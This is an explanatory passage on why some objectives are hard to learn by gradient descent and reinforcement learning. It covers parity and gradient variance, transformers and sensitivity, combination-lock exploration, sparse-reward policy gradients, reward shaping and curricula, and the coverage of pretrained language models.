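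With 30 switches there are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, targets. A variance of one in a billion means that the gradient typically differs from target to target by about one part in 33,000. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and the sampling noise in an average of m examples shrinks like 1/√m. Reducing the noise to the size of that difference would take about a billion examples, roughly as many as there are settings of the switches.

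The problem is much easier when the hidden set is small. If the learner has to find only three working switches out of 30, there are 4,060 candidates, so the bound on the variance is G²/4,060. Standard networks learn parities of a few bits.

### What the argument leaves open

This calculation describes the gradient at one setting of the weights. To prove that a whole training run fails, theorists use the statistical query model, in which the learner sees only averages over all the examples, each with a small error. Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that for every such learner, some parity function takes exponentially many queries to learn. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extends the result to gradients computed from a finite sample. In these proofs an adversary may choose the errors, although they are exponentially small.

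Ordinary training does not fit the model exactly. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual examples, even if the average gradient is nearly the same for every target. Shoshani and Shamir cite work by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon on a network that does something like this. Its contrived architecture and starting weights make stochastic gradient descent carry out Gaussian elimination, which lets it learn any parity. The claim that gradient descent cannot learn parity is therefore false unless it specifies the network.

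The averaging argument also does not show that any particular parity is hard to learn. It shows that the gradient is nearly the same for a billion different targets, but an engineer usually has one target in mind, such as the parity of all the bits. Standard networks fail to learn that parity as well.

Shoshani and Shamir explain this for networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian starting weights and a simple loss that rewards correlation with the target. At nearly all random weights, the gradient for any fixed parity is exponentially small in the size of S. If each training step also adds Gaussian noise, as in their theorem, the weights move almost at random. The theorem's constants are loose. For 30 bits, its guarantee of failure becomes meaningless within four steps, and guaranteeing failure with 99% probability over a million steps requires a set of more than 300 bits. In the experiments,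 training fails on much smaller sets. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) shows that the choice of starting weights can also decide whether a network learns the parity of all, or almost all, of its bits.

### Transformers that compute parity but do not learn it

Transformers use attention, in which each position in a sequence takes a weighted average of information from other positions. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) wrote down the weights of a two-layer transformer that computes the parity of a string of n bits. The first layer averages over the string to find k/n, the fraction of ones, and marks position k. The second layer checks whether k is odd or even. The transformer was right on every string they tested, at lengths up to 1,000.

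They then trained transformers with the same number of layers and attention heads and the same position encoding. None learned parity, under these or many other settings. To see why, they varied the one weight in their own solution that computes k/n. The error rose and fell so rapidly that gradient descent would hardly have been able to recover the solution after even a small change to the weight. In a string with 500 ones, for instance, raising that weight by 0.2% moves the mark from position 500 to position 501, which reverses the answer.

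The two-layer construction has some impractical features, such as position encodings that depend on the length of the string. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* gives a four-layer construction without these features and proves that one layer is never enough. A fairly ordinary transformer can therefore represent parity, so something other than a lack of expressive power must keep training from finding it.

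Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, show that the fragility extends beyond one construction. Their key quantity is average sensitivity, the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. It is n for parity, because every flip changes the answer, about √n for majority (whether most of the bits are ones), and 1 for checking whether the first bit is a one.

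A single bit shifts an average over n positions by only about 1/n. For that shift to reverse the answer, a later step must magnify it greatly. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size, can do this by dividing by a number close to zero, but then a slight change in the weights changes the magnification a great deal. Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer answers +1 or −1 and is wide enough for its depth, a tiny random change in its weights alters its outputs on long strings by a mean square of at least about (average sensitivity)/n. For parity this ratio is 1, which is as large a change as replacing every answer with 0. Solutions for parity are therefore sharp minima, points of low error surrounded by high error.

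In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity but hardly at all for the less sensitive functions. In the runs on 25-bit parity that converged, the error dropped suddenly and sharpness jumped at the same moment. Transformers therefore do sometimes learn parity at this length. The theorem describes the shape of the error around a solution for very long strings, but it does not establish what path training takes.

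Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study how much of the space of weights such functions occupy. They count the strings on which no single flip changes the answer. Parity has none. A transformer of width D with L layers and random weights, they prove, has at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

such strings of length N, with probability one, once N is large enough. Weights that compute parity at all lengths therefore have zero volume, and random initialisation almost surely misses them.

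The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The weights come from a uniform distribution over a bounded region, or from certain Gaussian distributions.
- Layer normalisation lacks the small constant that software normally adds to avoid division by zero. (With the constant, the network cannot compute any function that ever changes its answer on arbitrarily long strings.)
- The network must separate "yes" from "no" by a fixed margin at every length.
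- The strings are long. For a network of width 256 with four layers, the formula exceeds the total number of strings until N reaches about 207, so the theorem cannot take effect before then.

Kövér and colleagues call functions like parity "provably unlearnable" for long enough inputs, but they prove something weaker. Their theorem also covers the function that checks whether the first bit is a one, since every string has a bit that changes the answer when flipped, yet transformers learn this function reliably at moderate lengths. Gradient descent can therefore get close enough in practice to a function that has zero volume at the start of training. Their experiments are better evidence about parity than the theorem is, since networks trained on parity still did not acquire the right sensitivity.

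### Seven theories against experiment

Most theories of transformers concern what some setting of the weights can compute. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with what transformers learn. They derived predictions for tasks where the literature had none. Six of the theories are about representation, and the seventh is Hahn and Rofin's account of sensitivity.

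The experiments covered 19 tasks, including parity, majority, binary addition, matching brackets, looking up items in a list and finding connections in graphs. For each task, a four-layer transformer of width 256 was trained on inputs of size 8 to 256, with between 256 and 65,536 training examples and five random seeds. A task counted as easy if any seed, with any number of examples, reached 90% accuracy at the largest input size, on a scale where guessing scores 0%. Eight tasks were easy and eleven were hard.

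The table counts how many predictions of each kind these experiments confirmed.

| Theory | How it models a transformer | "Easy" confirmed | "Hard" confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Attention that selects one earlier position | 6 of 8 | 9 of 11 |
| AC⁰ | Shallow circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates | 7 of 13 | 5 of 6 |
| TC⁰ | Shallow circuits that can also count | 8 of 17 | 2 of 2 |
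| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier symbols | 6 of 7 | 10 of 12 |
| MPC | Machines that exchange messages in a few rounds | 8 of 17 | 2 of 2 |
| BAPO | Limited information passing from earlier to later positions | 7 of 13 | 5 of 6 |
| Sensitivity | Functions that depend on many bits have sharp minima | 5 of 8 | 1 of 1 |
| All seven | | 47 of 83 | 34 of 40 |

Predictions of "hard" came true 85% of the time and predictions of "easy" 57% of the time. Part of this gap reflects the tasks, because calling all 19 hard would have been right about 58% of the time (and would have beaten TC⁰ and MPC overall). The rest arises because training can't solve a task that no setting of the weights solves, whereas a prediction of "easy" usually rests on a solution someone built by hand, which training may not find. For TC⁰ the basis is weaker, since "easy" means only that the theory does not rule the task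 out. C-RASP did best at predicting easy tasks, perhaps because each of those predictions comes with a short program that translates directly into a transformer.

A theory can also make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. Star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP all predict that parity is hard because their models cannot express it. Yet the transformers trained on 65,536 examples of 8 bits each reached only 49.7% to 59.1% accuracy on those same examples, even though a lookup table with 256 entries would have been perfect. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is optimisation, and suspect that the sensitivity account comes closest to describing the mechanism.

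That account can hardly explain all of the failure at 8 bits, though. Its theorem is about long strings, Hahn and Rofin's transformers sometimes learned 25 bits, and the gradient argument gives a variance of 1/256, which is not small. Some of the failure must come from this architecture and training budget. The same caution applies to other tasks in the "hard" column. Accuracy on binary addition, for example, was still improving with more data.

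Results differed for pretrained language models. With reasoning switched off, the five tested models reliably solved only two kinds of task, both equivalent to checking whether a list contains some item. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at sizes up to 128, the largest tested.

### Intermediate steps

Reasoning helps because it breaks a function into steps. To find the parity of a string, a model can write down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each parity depends only on the previous one and one new bit, so flipping any other bit has no direct effect on it. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded however long the string is, and they found little sharpness even at lengths of around 300.

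Kim and Suzuki study a one-layer transformer that combines bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one bit is left. They prove that it can learn any parity in a single gradient update if the training data include the correct value at every intermediate step. They also prove that without those values, no algorithm that relies on a polynomial number of slightly inaccurate gradients does appreciably better than guessing on a random parity of this kind. The intermediate values help because a step that combines two bits out of 30 has only 435 possible pairs, so by the earlier calculation the gradient can carry far more information about the right one.

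This kind of supervision gives away much of the answer, however, because someone who can label the steps must already know which bits belong to the hidden set. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine whether blank working space is enough. They define a task's globality as the smallest number of input symbols that together give some usable information about the answer to a learner that also knows how often each symbol occurs. Knowing those counts settles the parity of all the bits, so the measure is informative only for hidden subsets. They conjecture that transformers can efficiently learn to beat guessing only when globality stays constant as the input grows.

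Abbe and colleagues' main example is a graph that forms either one ring of 2n points or two separate rings of n points each. The network has to tell whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the network must combine at least n of them to learn anything. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 iterations, each on 512 new examples, when n was 7 or more. For a version with three rings, they prove that gradient descent fails under certain technical assumptions. They extend the proof to networks that may write on a scratchpad but receive no guidance about what to write there.

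A scratchpad with suitable supervised steps overcomes the barrier. It works best when each step depends only on the task and the previous state, because the network can then repeat the same step on longer inputs. Networks trained this way on parities of up to 30 bits could also solve parities of 50 to 55 bits.

A learner can also pick up the steps when only some of its data includes worked examples. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on 50-bit parities. A quarter of the sequences wrote out the running parities, and the rest gave only the final answer. After more than ten million sequences, the model's most probable response was still a guess with no working. But about a quarter of the responses sampled at random from the model contained the full working, and these were correct.

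Reinforcement learning on correct answers then raised accuracy to 100% within a small number of further examples. In its simplest form, this training keeps the model's correct responses and trains on them again. Bare guesses are right half the time and worked responses nearly always, so each round doubles the odds of a worked response, for example from 1:3 to 2:3 to 4:3. Starting from 1%, worked responses would become the majority after seven rounds, but if the model never produces one, this training cannot make them more common. For a simplified linear model, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the whole procedure is efficient as long as worked examples are not exponentially rare in the number of bits.

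### From Boolean functions to policies

Some of this applies directly to policies. Suppose an agent sees the 30 switches but not the lamp, and must choose between two doors. The left door gives a reward of 1 if the lamp is on, and the right door gives a reward of 1 if it is off. The agent's expected reward is 1/2 plus half the correlation between the lamp's true state and the agent's preference for the left door. So the gradient of the reward again depends on the hidden set only through a correlation with one of a billion parities, and the gradient's variance is just as small. A small network can represent a perfect policy, and about forty trials provide enough information to find it by algebra, but an agent trained by standard gradient methods from random weights would do no better than guessing.

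Most tasks that people train agents on are not like this. The argument applies only when there is a large family of possible targets that are uncorrelated on the inputs the agent meets, so that a nearly correct policy earns no more than a random one. A robot that finds the cheese in half of its mazes earns more than one that finds it in none, and gradient descent can use that difference to improve the policy. Transformers also tend to generalize in ways that are less sensitive to individual inputs, which may affect which of several equally rewarded goals an agent learns.

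The limit also applies only to what gradient descent can train into the weights, not to everything the trained system can do. A language model that can write and run code could use Gaussian elimination to recover the hidden set from the same examples from which gradient descent would learn nothing.

Finally, a hard function makes an objective hard to learn only if every good policy has to compute it. Suppose the agent can see the lamp and flip the switches, and its objective is to turn the lamp on. Predicting the lamp's state from the switches is as hard as before, but the agent does not need to, because it can flip one switch after another until the lamp lights.

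## Why a good policy can be too hard to discover by trial and error

An agent can light the lamp by trial and error because it sees a result after every flip. Trial and error works much less well when the agent gets no reward until it has made a long run of correct choices.

### A combination lock with 20 steps

The standard example is a combination lock. At each of 20 steps, the agent presses one of two buttons. The right button takes the agent to the next step, and the other ends the episode. The right button may differ from step to step. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it presses the right button at all 20 steps, and no reward otherwise.

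An agent that presses buttons at random opens the lock with probability (1/2)^20, or about once in a million episodes. With 30 steps, it would succeed about once in a billion. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the lock to show how badly ε-greedy, a common exploration method, can fail. An ε-greedy agent usually chooses the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally chooses one at random. Until it first opens the lock, all its estimates are zero, so it chooses between the buttons at random.

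Now suppose the agent can see which step it has reached and remembers what it has tried there. It repeats the buttons it knows to be right, and at the first step where it doesn't know, it presses one it hasn't tried. Each failed episode reveals the right button for one more step, so the agent opens the lock within 21 episodes. On average, it guesses right at half of the steps and needs 11 episodes.

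Both agents have the same objective, environment and reward. They differ only in how they explore, which is why one takes 21 episodes to open the lock and the other takes a million.

The systematic rule generalizes to optimism, which means treating an action as promising until experience shows otherwise. One algorithm in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* adds a bonus to each action's estimated value. The bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. The number of episodes this algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps.

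Counting visits works only if the agent can recognise a state when it returns to it, and a robot with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) presents HOMER, an algorithm that learns to group observations that come from the same underlying situation and trains policies to reach each group. HOMER consistently found a near-optimal policy on a problem where random search would find the best reward with probability 10^−100, and it outperformed standard algorithms, including some with exploration bonuses.

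### Why learning stalls when success is rare

Policy gradient methods, which shift the weights to make rewarded actions more probable, have a further difficulty with rare rewards. Suppose a single weight θ controls the agent's probability of success:

p = σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns nothing, the expected reward is p. Its derivative is e^(−θ)/(1 + e^(−θ))², which is the product of 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and e^(−θ)/(1 + e^(−θ)). The first factor is p and the second is 1 − p, so the gradient is

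dp/dθ = p(1 − p).

The gradient is 1/4 at p = 1/2 but only about one in a million at p = one in a million. If each update adds the gradient to θ, reaching p = 1/2 takes about 110 updates from p = 0.01 and about a million from p = one in a million. The gradient also vanishes when p is close to 1, but by then the agent is already succeeding. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves a more general version for agents that can succeed, fail or fall back on a partly rewarded answer. If any of these outcomes has probability q, the gradient is at most a constant times 1 − q, so learning stalls when failure is nearly certain, just as it does when success is.

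In practice, the training program must estimate the gradient from sampled episodes. In the simplest method, an episode without reward contributes nothing, so at p = one in a million, a batch of 1,000 episodes gives an estimate of zero 99.9% of the time. Some methods compare G attempts at the same task, and *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that these get a signal with probability about Gp. With a step size of 1, each success multiplies the odds of succeeding by about 2.7. The first success takes a million episodes on average, the second about 370,000 and the third about 135,000, so most of the episodes come before the first success.

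Small steps and missing information are separate problems, and the natural policy gradient solves only the first. This variant of the method divides the gradient by a measure of how strongly the weight affects the agent's behaviour. Here that measure is also p(1 − p), so θ rises by 1 at every update, and p goes from one in a million to 1/2 in 14 updates. But this requires the exact gradient. If no episode succeeds, the estimated gradient is zero, and dividing it by a small number still gives zero.

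Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that even exact gradients can be too small to help on a long chain of states with four actions in each state and a reward only at the far end. If the policy gives the right action a probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4), where H is roughly the length of the chain. The theorem's constants are loose, so it covers the gradient only for chains of about 560 states or more. At 560 states, the bound is about 10^−67. Many higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use the curvature of the reward don't help. A training program that stops when the gradient is nearly zero would stop with a policy far from the best.

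Agarwal and colleagues note that this is a weakness of methods that look for a small gradient, because systematic exploration solves the same chain in a polynomial number of trials. *PC-PG* (2020) combines the two approaches by adding directed exploration to a policy gradient method. It tests the method on a pair of locks, one with a reward of 5 at the end and the other with a reward of 2. An agent that has opened one lock must still try the other. The method keeps a collection of policies, which together visited the states of both locks almost evenly.

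Good exploration does not guarantee fast learning either. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs an environment, with at most three actions per state, in which the number of updates grows faster than exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of the task. This happens even with exact gradients, a starting policy that gives every action the same probability, and episodes that are equally likely to start in any state. The agent can't learn the right action in one state until it has learned what to do in others nearer the end. Until then, the right action looks bad and loses probability, and it recovers slowly because the gradient has become small. Ignoring constants, the learning time for each state is at least the time for the state two places nearer the end, raised to the power 1.5. At that rate, if one state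 takes 1,000 updates, the state two places further from the end takes about 32,000, and the next two in this sequence take 5.6 million and 13 billion. With exact gradients, the natural policy gradient avoids this problem, and the number of updates it needs does not depend on the number of states.

### A good representation is not enough

A systematic learner can easily learn to open the lock because a wrong button ends the episode immediately. If the episode instead continued after a mistake, and the agent learned only at the end whether the lock had opened, it would be guessing a password with 2^20 possibilities. Any learner would then need about half a million attempts on average.

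Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) use a problem of this kind in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* to show that having the right features does not guarantee efficient learning. The environment is a tree where each choice leads left or right. After 20 choices, there are 2^20 possible endpoints, and only one has a reward. The agent knows the whole tree and can jump to any state, but doesn't know where the reward is.

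A very simple representation can represent a perfect policy. Its only feature is +1 for left and −1 for right, and each level of the tree has a weight of +1 or −1. At each level, the agent multiplies each action's feature by that level's weight and takes the action with the higher result. Some setting of these 20 weights leads to the reward, but each of the 2^20 settings leads to a different endpoint, so the representation doesn't narrow the search.

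The full theorem holds even if, in every state, one action earns clearly more than the other and the features separate the two by a clear margin. Any algorithm that reliably finds a good policy still needs on the order of 2^H or 2^d episodes, whichever is smaller, where H is the number of steps and d is the number of features. The problem becomes easy if the agent can watch an expert, since one successful run reveals all 20 choices. In environments without randomness, it also becomes tractable if a weighted sum of the features gives the exact value of every action, and not only which action is best.

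Du and colleagues argue that their constructions are not pathological. In a related result about features that predict values approximately, they show that almost any random choice of features makes the tree hard. This is good evidence that better features alone are not a general solution. It is weaker evidence about practical tasks, because many of them give clues to where rewards are, while the tree has a single reward and no clues to its location.

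### When exploring is harder than predicting

A learner may also have enough episodes but not enough computing power to use them. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) ask whether a learner that can solve prediction problems efficiently can also explore efficiently.

Some environments have only a few hidden states but rich observations. For example, a robot might move between ten rooms and see a new camera image every time. Each image can come from only one room, so a function called the decoder maps images to rooms, but the robot doesn't know this function. The number of episodes the robot needs is manageable, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible decoders. The problem is computing time, which without further assumptions grows with the number of decoders itself, and that number can be enormous.

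The corresponding prediction problem is a form of regression. The learner receives images labeled 0 or 1 and has to estimate the probability of a 1 for new images. This probability depends only on the room. A label might record whether the robot had a radio signal. Earlier work had shown that finding a good policy is at least as hard as this regression problem, and Golowich and colleagues asked whether it can be harder.

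Their proof uses the same parity problem as the lamp example, except that each label is correct only with probability 1/2 + δ. They assume that as δ shrinks, the computing time needed to find the hidden set of bits grows faster than any power of 1/δ. If so, learning can take far more computing time when the labels have an advantage of about δ² than when they have an advantage of about δ.

A small example with two steps shows how the δ² arises:

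1. The hidden state is a random bit b. The agent sees a random string and its noisy parity label, except that the label is reversed when b is 1. (It also sees an encrypted copy of b, so that the observation always determines the hidden state.)
2. The agent chooses a bit a. The next hidden state is 0 if a equals b, and 1 if it doesn't.
3. The agent sees a second observation, which depends on the new state in the same way.

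To reach state 0, a perfect policy works out b from the first observation and chooses the same bit. In the regression problem, the learner's labels carry information about b, so it can use them to undo the reversal. This leaves a parity problem with an advantage proportional to δ.

An exploring agent gets no such labels and can only compare its two observations. It can cancel out b by adding the two strings bit by bit, adding the two parity labels and its own action, and keeping only whether each sum is odd or even. This gives one new parity example, but its label is right only if the original labels were both right or both wrong. If each original label was right 51% of the time, the new one is right with probability 0.51² + 0.49² = 0.5002, so the advantage over guessing falls from 0.01 to 0.0002.

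In this example, an agent that chooses at random reaches state 0 half the time, so exploration is hard only if the agent must reach it nearly always. The main theorem therefore uses longer tasks, in which random actions explore badly. In the theorem, exploration means finding a set of policies that, between them, reach every hidden state about as often as any policy could. Let H be the number of steps, A the number of actions, S the number of hidden states and |Φ| the number of possible decoders. Under the parity assumption, for any power C there is a family of environments in which exploration takes at least (HAS log|Φ|)^C times as long as regression.

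A second theorem, which relies on a different cryptographic assumption, covers agents that seek a reward. Even if the agent can use a ready-made regression program any number of times, it needs roughly exponential time to find a good policy unless the program is extraordinarily accurate. This holds even though the best policies have short descriptions. In these environments, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same mixture of hidden states, so the agent cannot construct informative labels for the program to learn from.

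These results are conditional and concern environments built to be hard. Golowich and colleagues list cases where solving regression is enough, including tasks with a single step and environments without randomness, such as the lock. Regression is also enough if the learner is given data that already covers the relevant states.

### Changing the training process

When an agent is very unlikely to succeed by chance, engineers usually change the training process, which may make the same objective learnable.

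One method is reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress. If the password with 2^20 possibilities gave a small reward after each correct press, the agent would need at most two episodes, one to discover the right buttons and one to press them. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which video-generating models learned to solve puzzles. Rewarding only complete solutions was enough for mazes, which the models could often solve before this training. It gave little useful signal for Sokoban and FlowFree, which the models almost never solved at first, but rewarding partly correct solutions helped.

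Extra rewards can also change which policy is best. Suppose a robot mouse starts ten steps from the cheese and gets 10 points for reaching it, plus 1 point for every step towards it. The episode ends at the cheese or after 100 steps. Going straight to the cheese earns 20 points. The best policy, however, is to step back and forth and reach the cheese only on the hundredth step, which takes 55 steps forward and 45 back and earns 65 points.

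*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies the additions that never cause this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. With γ = 1, the additions along any route sum to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, so the mouse would lose as much by stepping back as it gained by stepping forward. If the potential is the same wherever an episode can end, every route from a given start gets the same total addition, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of addition, apart from one that only rescales the whole reward, can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

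A safe potential can still guide training poorly. If it depends on the straight-line distance to the cheese and there is a wall in the way, the mouse may learn to push against the wall. The best policy is still to go around it, but training may take longer to find that policy than it would without shaping.

Another method is a curriculum, in which the agent practises on easier tasks first. Once it can open a ten-step lock, it needs only one more correct guess to open an 11-step lock that begins with the same combination. *TorsionNet* (2020) calculates that, with a series of locks of increasing length, random exploration needs on the order of AT³ samples, where A is the number of actions and T the number of steps in the longest lock, compared with 2^T when starting with the longest lock. For two actions and 20 steps, this is about 16,000 samples compared with a million, ignoring constants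 and logarithms. *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that solving a suitable series of tasks, without any exploration bonus, takes less computation than solving the hard one alone.

A series of easier tasks helps only if practice on them carries over to the harder ones. If every lock had an unrelated combination, practice on the short combinations would not help with the long one. McAleer and colleagues could build a curriculum for the Rubik's Cube by working outward from the solved position because they knew the goal and could reverse every move.

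Demonstrations can provide a curriculum when nobody can place the agent near the goal directly. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses an existing policy as a guide. At first, the guide acts for most of the episode and the learner takes over for the last few steps. As the learner improves, it takes over earlier, until it no longer needs the guide. On the lock, the learner would first guess only the last button, then the last two, and so on.

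The guide does not have to be very good. A guide that presses the right button 90% of the time reaches the last step of the lock in about 14% of episodes, while random pressing gets there about once in half a million episodes. Uchendu and colleagues prove that if the guide visits the important states often enough, even ε-greedy exploration needs only a polynomial number of samples. However, starting the learner from the guide's policy can fail. In one of their experiments, a partly trained policy got worse because the network that estimated the value of its actions was still untrained and gave it bad signals.

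A hint can replace a full demonstration. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a model hints when all of its unaided attempts at a problem have failed. Suppose the model succeeds in one of every 1,000 unaided attempts and one of every five attempts with a hint. Eight unaided attempts then have a 0.8% chance of producing at least one success, while four unaided attempts followed by four with hints have a 59% chance.

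### How closely real tasks resemble the lock

In an environment without randomness, with A actions and T steps, a learner must in the worst case try about half of the A^T possible action sequences. If most tasks were like this, random exploration would almost never work, yet many successful systems use it. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) investigated why in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They mapped every state of 155 environments from common benchmarks, mostly video games. Some of these environments had tens of millions of states.

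A very simple way for an agent to choose an action is to work out the average return from taking each action and then acting at random until the end, and pick the action with the highest average. This gave an optimal policy in 104 of the 155 environments, so in many of them a good move helps even if the moves after it are random. PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

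The lock also has this property. If the first button is right, pressing the rest at random succeeds about once in 2^19 tries, whereas it never succeeds if the first button is wrong, so it takes about half a million random runs to notice the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define an "effective horizon" that combines how many steps an algorithm must plan ahead with how many random runs it needs to compare the results. In their analysis, the amount of training needed is exponential only in this number. The effective horizon is about as long as the lock itself, but in most of the benchmark environments it is much shorter than the task.

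Earlier theoretical work, such as *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018), describes several properties that make random exploration sufficient. A related measure is the number of random episodes needed to try every action in every state. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the effective horizon predicted the performance of real algorithms better than these earlier measures did. One likely reason is that an agent can often find the best policy without trying every action in every state.

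Their sample is limited to environments without randomness, the longest of which lasts 200 steps, and they shortened some tasks to keep the number of states manageable. Most of the environments are games, whose designers have good reason to give players frequent feedback. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the work to environments with randomness. It tests an algorithm that explores at random and relies on a short effective horizon. The algorithm found an optimal policy 85% of the time where PPO and another standard algorithm, DQN, both did, and never where both failed.

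The lock is therefore a poor model of a typical benchmark but a reasonable model of the tasks on which these algorithms fail. The effective horizon also depends on the reward and the agent's starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues could use it to predict when reward shaping would help, and when starting with a policy trained on human play instead of a random one would.

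## How a pretrained model limits what reinforcement learning can find

A good starting policy matters even more for language models than for agents that play video games. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. If a correct answer required ten specific tokens, random choice would produce it about once in 10^50 attempts. Developers therefore start reinforcement learning from a base model, which has learned to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The base model can write grammatical sentences and plausible algebra, and it may solve a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, which gives training something to reinforce. If it would succeed only once in a billion attempts, training is unlikely to encounter a correct answer to reinforce.

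### The coverage coefficient

Coverage is how much probability the starting model gives to near-optimal responses. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove that poor coverage makes learning slow for a broad class of algorithms.

Let π_ref(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, and let π*(y|x) be the same probability under the optimal policy. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

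C_cov = max over x and y of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x).

A large coefficient means poor coverage. For example, if the optimal policy always gives one particular response and the starting model gives it once in 1,000 attempts, the coefficient is 1,000.

Developers often penalise the model for drifting from its starting policy, which helps keep its text fluent. The objective is then the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the starting ones. The optimal policy for this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(R_max/β).

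The lower bound concerns the number of responses a learner has to sample. To find a near-optimal policy, it must draw at least on the order of

min{ C_cov, exp(R_max/β) }

samples, unless it asks for the reward of a large share of all possible responses. Since C_cov never exceeds the second term, the minimum is always C_cov. The second term shows how the penalty caps the cost.

Suppose a prompt has one correct response, which earns a reward of 1, and the starting model gives it once in a million attempts. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies that response's probability by e^20, or about 485 million, before rescaling. It then gives the correct response 99.8% of the time, so C_cov is about 998,000 and the learner needs about a million samples. With β = 0.1, the factor is only e^10, or about 22,000, and C_cov falls to about 21,600. The learner needs fewer samples because the stronger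 penalty makes even the optimal policy fail about 98% of the time.

The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden response. The learner may sample from the starting model or from any of a family of adjusted versions of it, but very few of these versions are likely to produce the hidden response. The learner can search for the right adjustment, which takes a number of samples exponential in the number of adjustable features. Otherwise it has to keep sampling the starting model until the response turns up. (The formal theorem is somewhat weaker than the formula above. With R_max = 1 it has exp(1/(2β)) as the second term, and it needs at least about 1/β³ features. For β = 0.05, that means 8,000 features and a guarantee of about 22,000 samples instead of a million, ignoring constants.)

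### Why rewards can be few when samples are many

The bound is on the number of samples, not the number of rewards, and the difference matters when each reward takes a lot of work to obtain. For example, a model can write a proof in seconds, but a mathematician may need a day to check it.

In the theorem's setting, the differences in reward between responses depend on a weighted sum of d features. A learner with unlimited computing power could examine the features of every possible response and request a reward only when it would reveal something new about the weights. About d² rewards are then enough, ignoring factors for accuracy and confidence, however poor the coverage is. A learner with limited computing power can see a response's features only after sampling it. It could still learn from a few rewards, but it would first have to sample responses whose rewards tell it something new about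 the weights.

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs of responses from the starting model but obtains rewards only when a pair differs in some way that earlier pairs did not. The number of rewards therefore stays small, while the number of samples grows with C_cov, as the lower bound requires. The policy it returns also needs about C_cov samples from the starting model to produce each response. In experiments, *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) found that deliberate exploration based on the model's internal representations required a checker to examine fewer answers than random sampling did for most combinations of model and task.

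The theorem assumes linear softmax policies, in which the features are fixed and training adjusts only the weights on them. This is like freezing every layer of a network except the last. Ordinary training changes all the layers, so it can change the features too. The theorem also assumes that the learner has no teacher and only a single prompt, so it has no easier problems to practise on.

Coverage of individual steps can be much better than coverage of whole answers. If an answer has 20 steps and the starting model gets each one right half the time, it produces a fully correct answer about once in a million attempts. A perfect policy is therefore about a million times more likely than the starting model to get the whole answer right, but only twice as likely to get each step right. Foster and colleagues show that exploring step by step can replace the larger ratio with the smaller one,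 under an extra assumption about how the optimal policy is represented.

### Groups of answers that give no signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses rewards that a program can check. In mathematics, the reward is typically 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A standard algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model samples k answers to a problem, and GRPO gives each answer an advantage:

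advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation.

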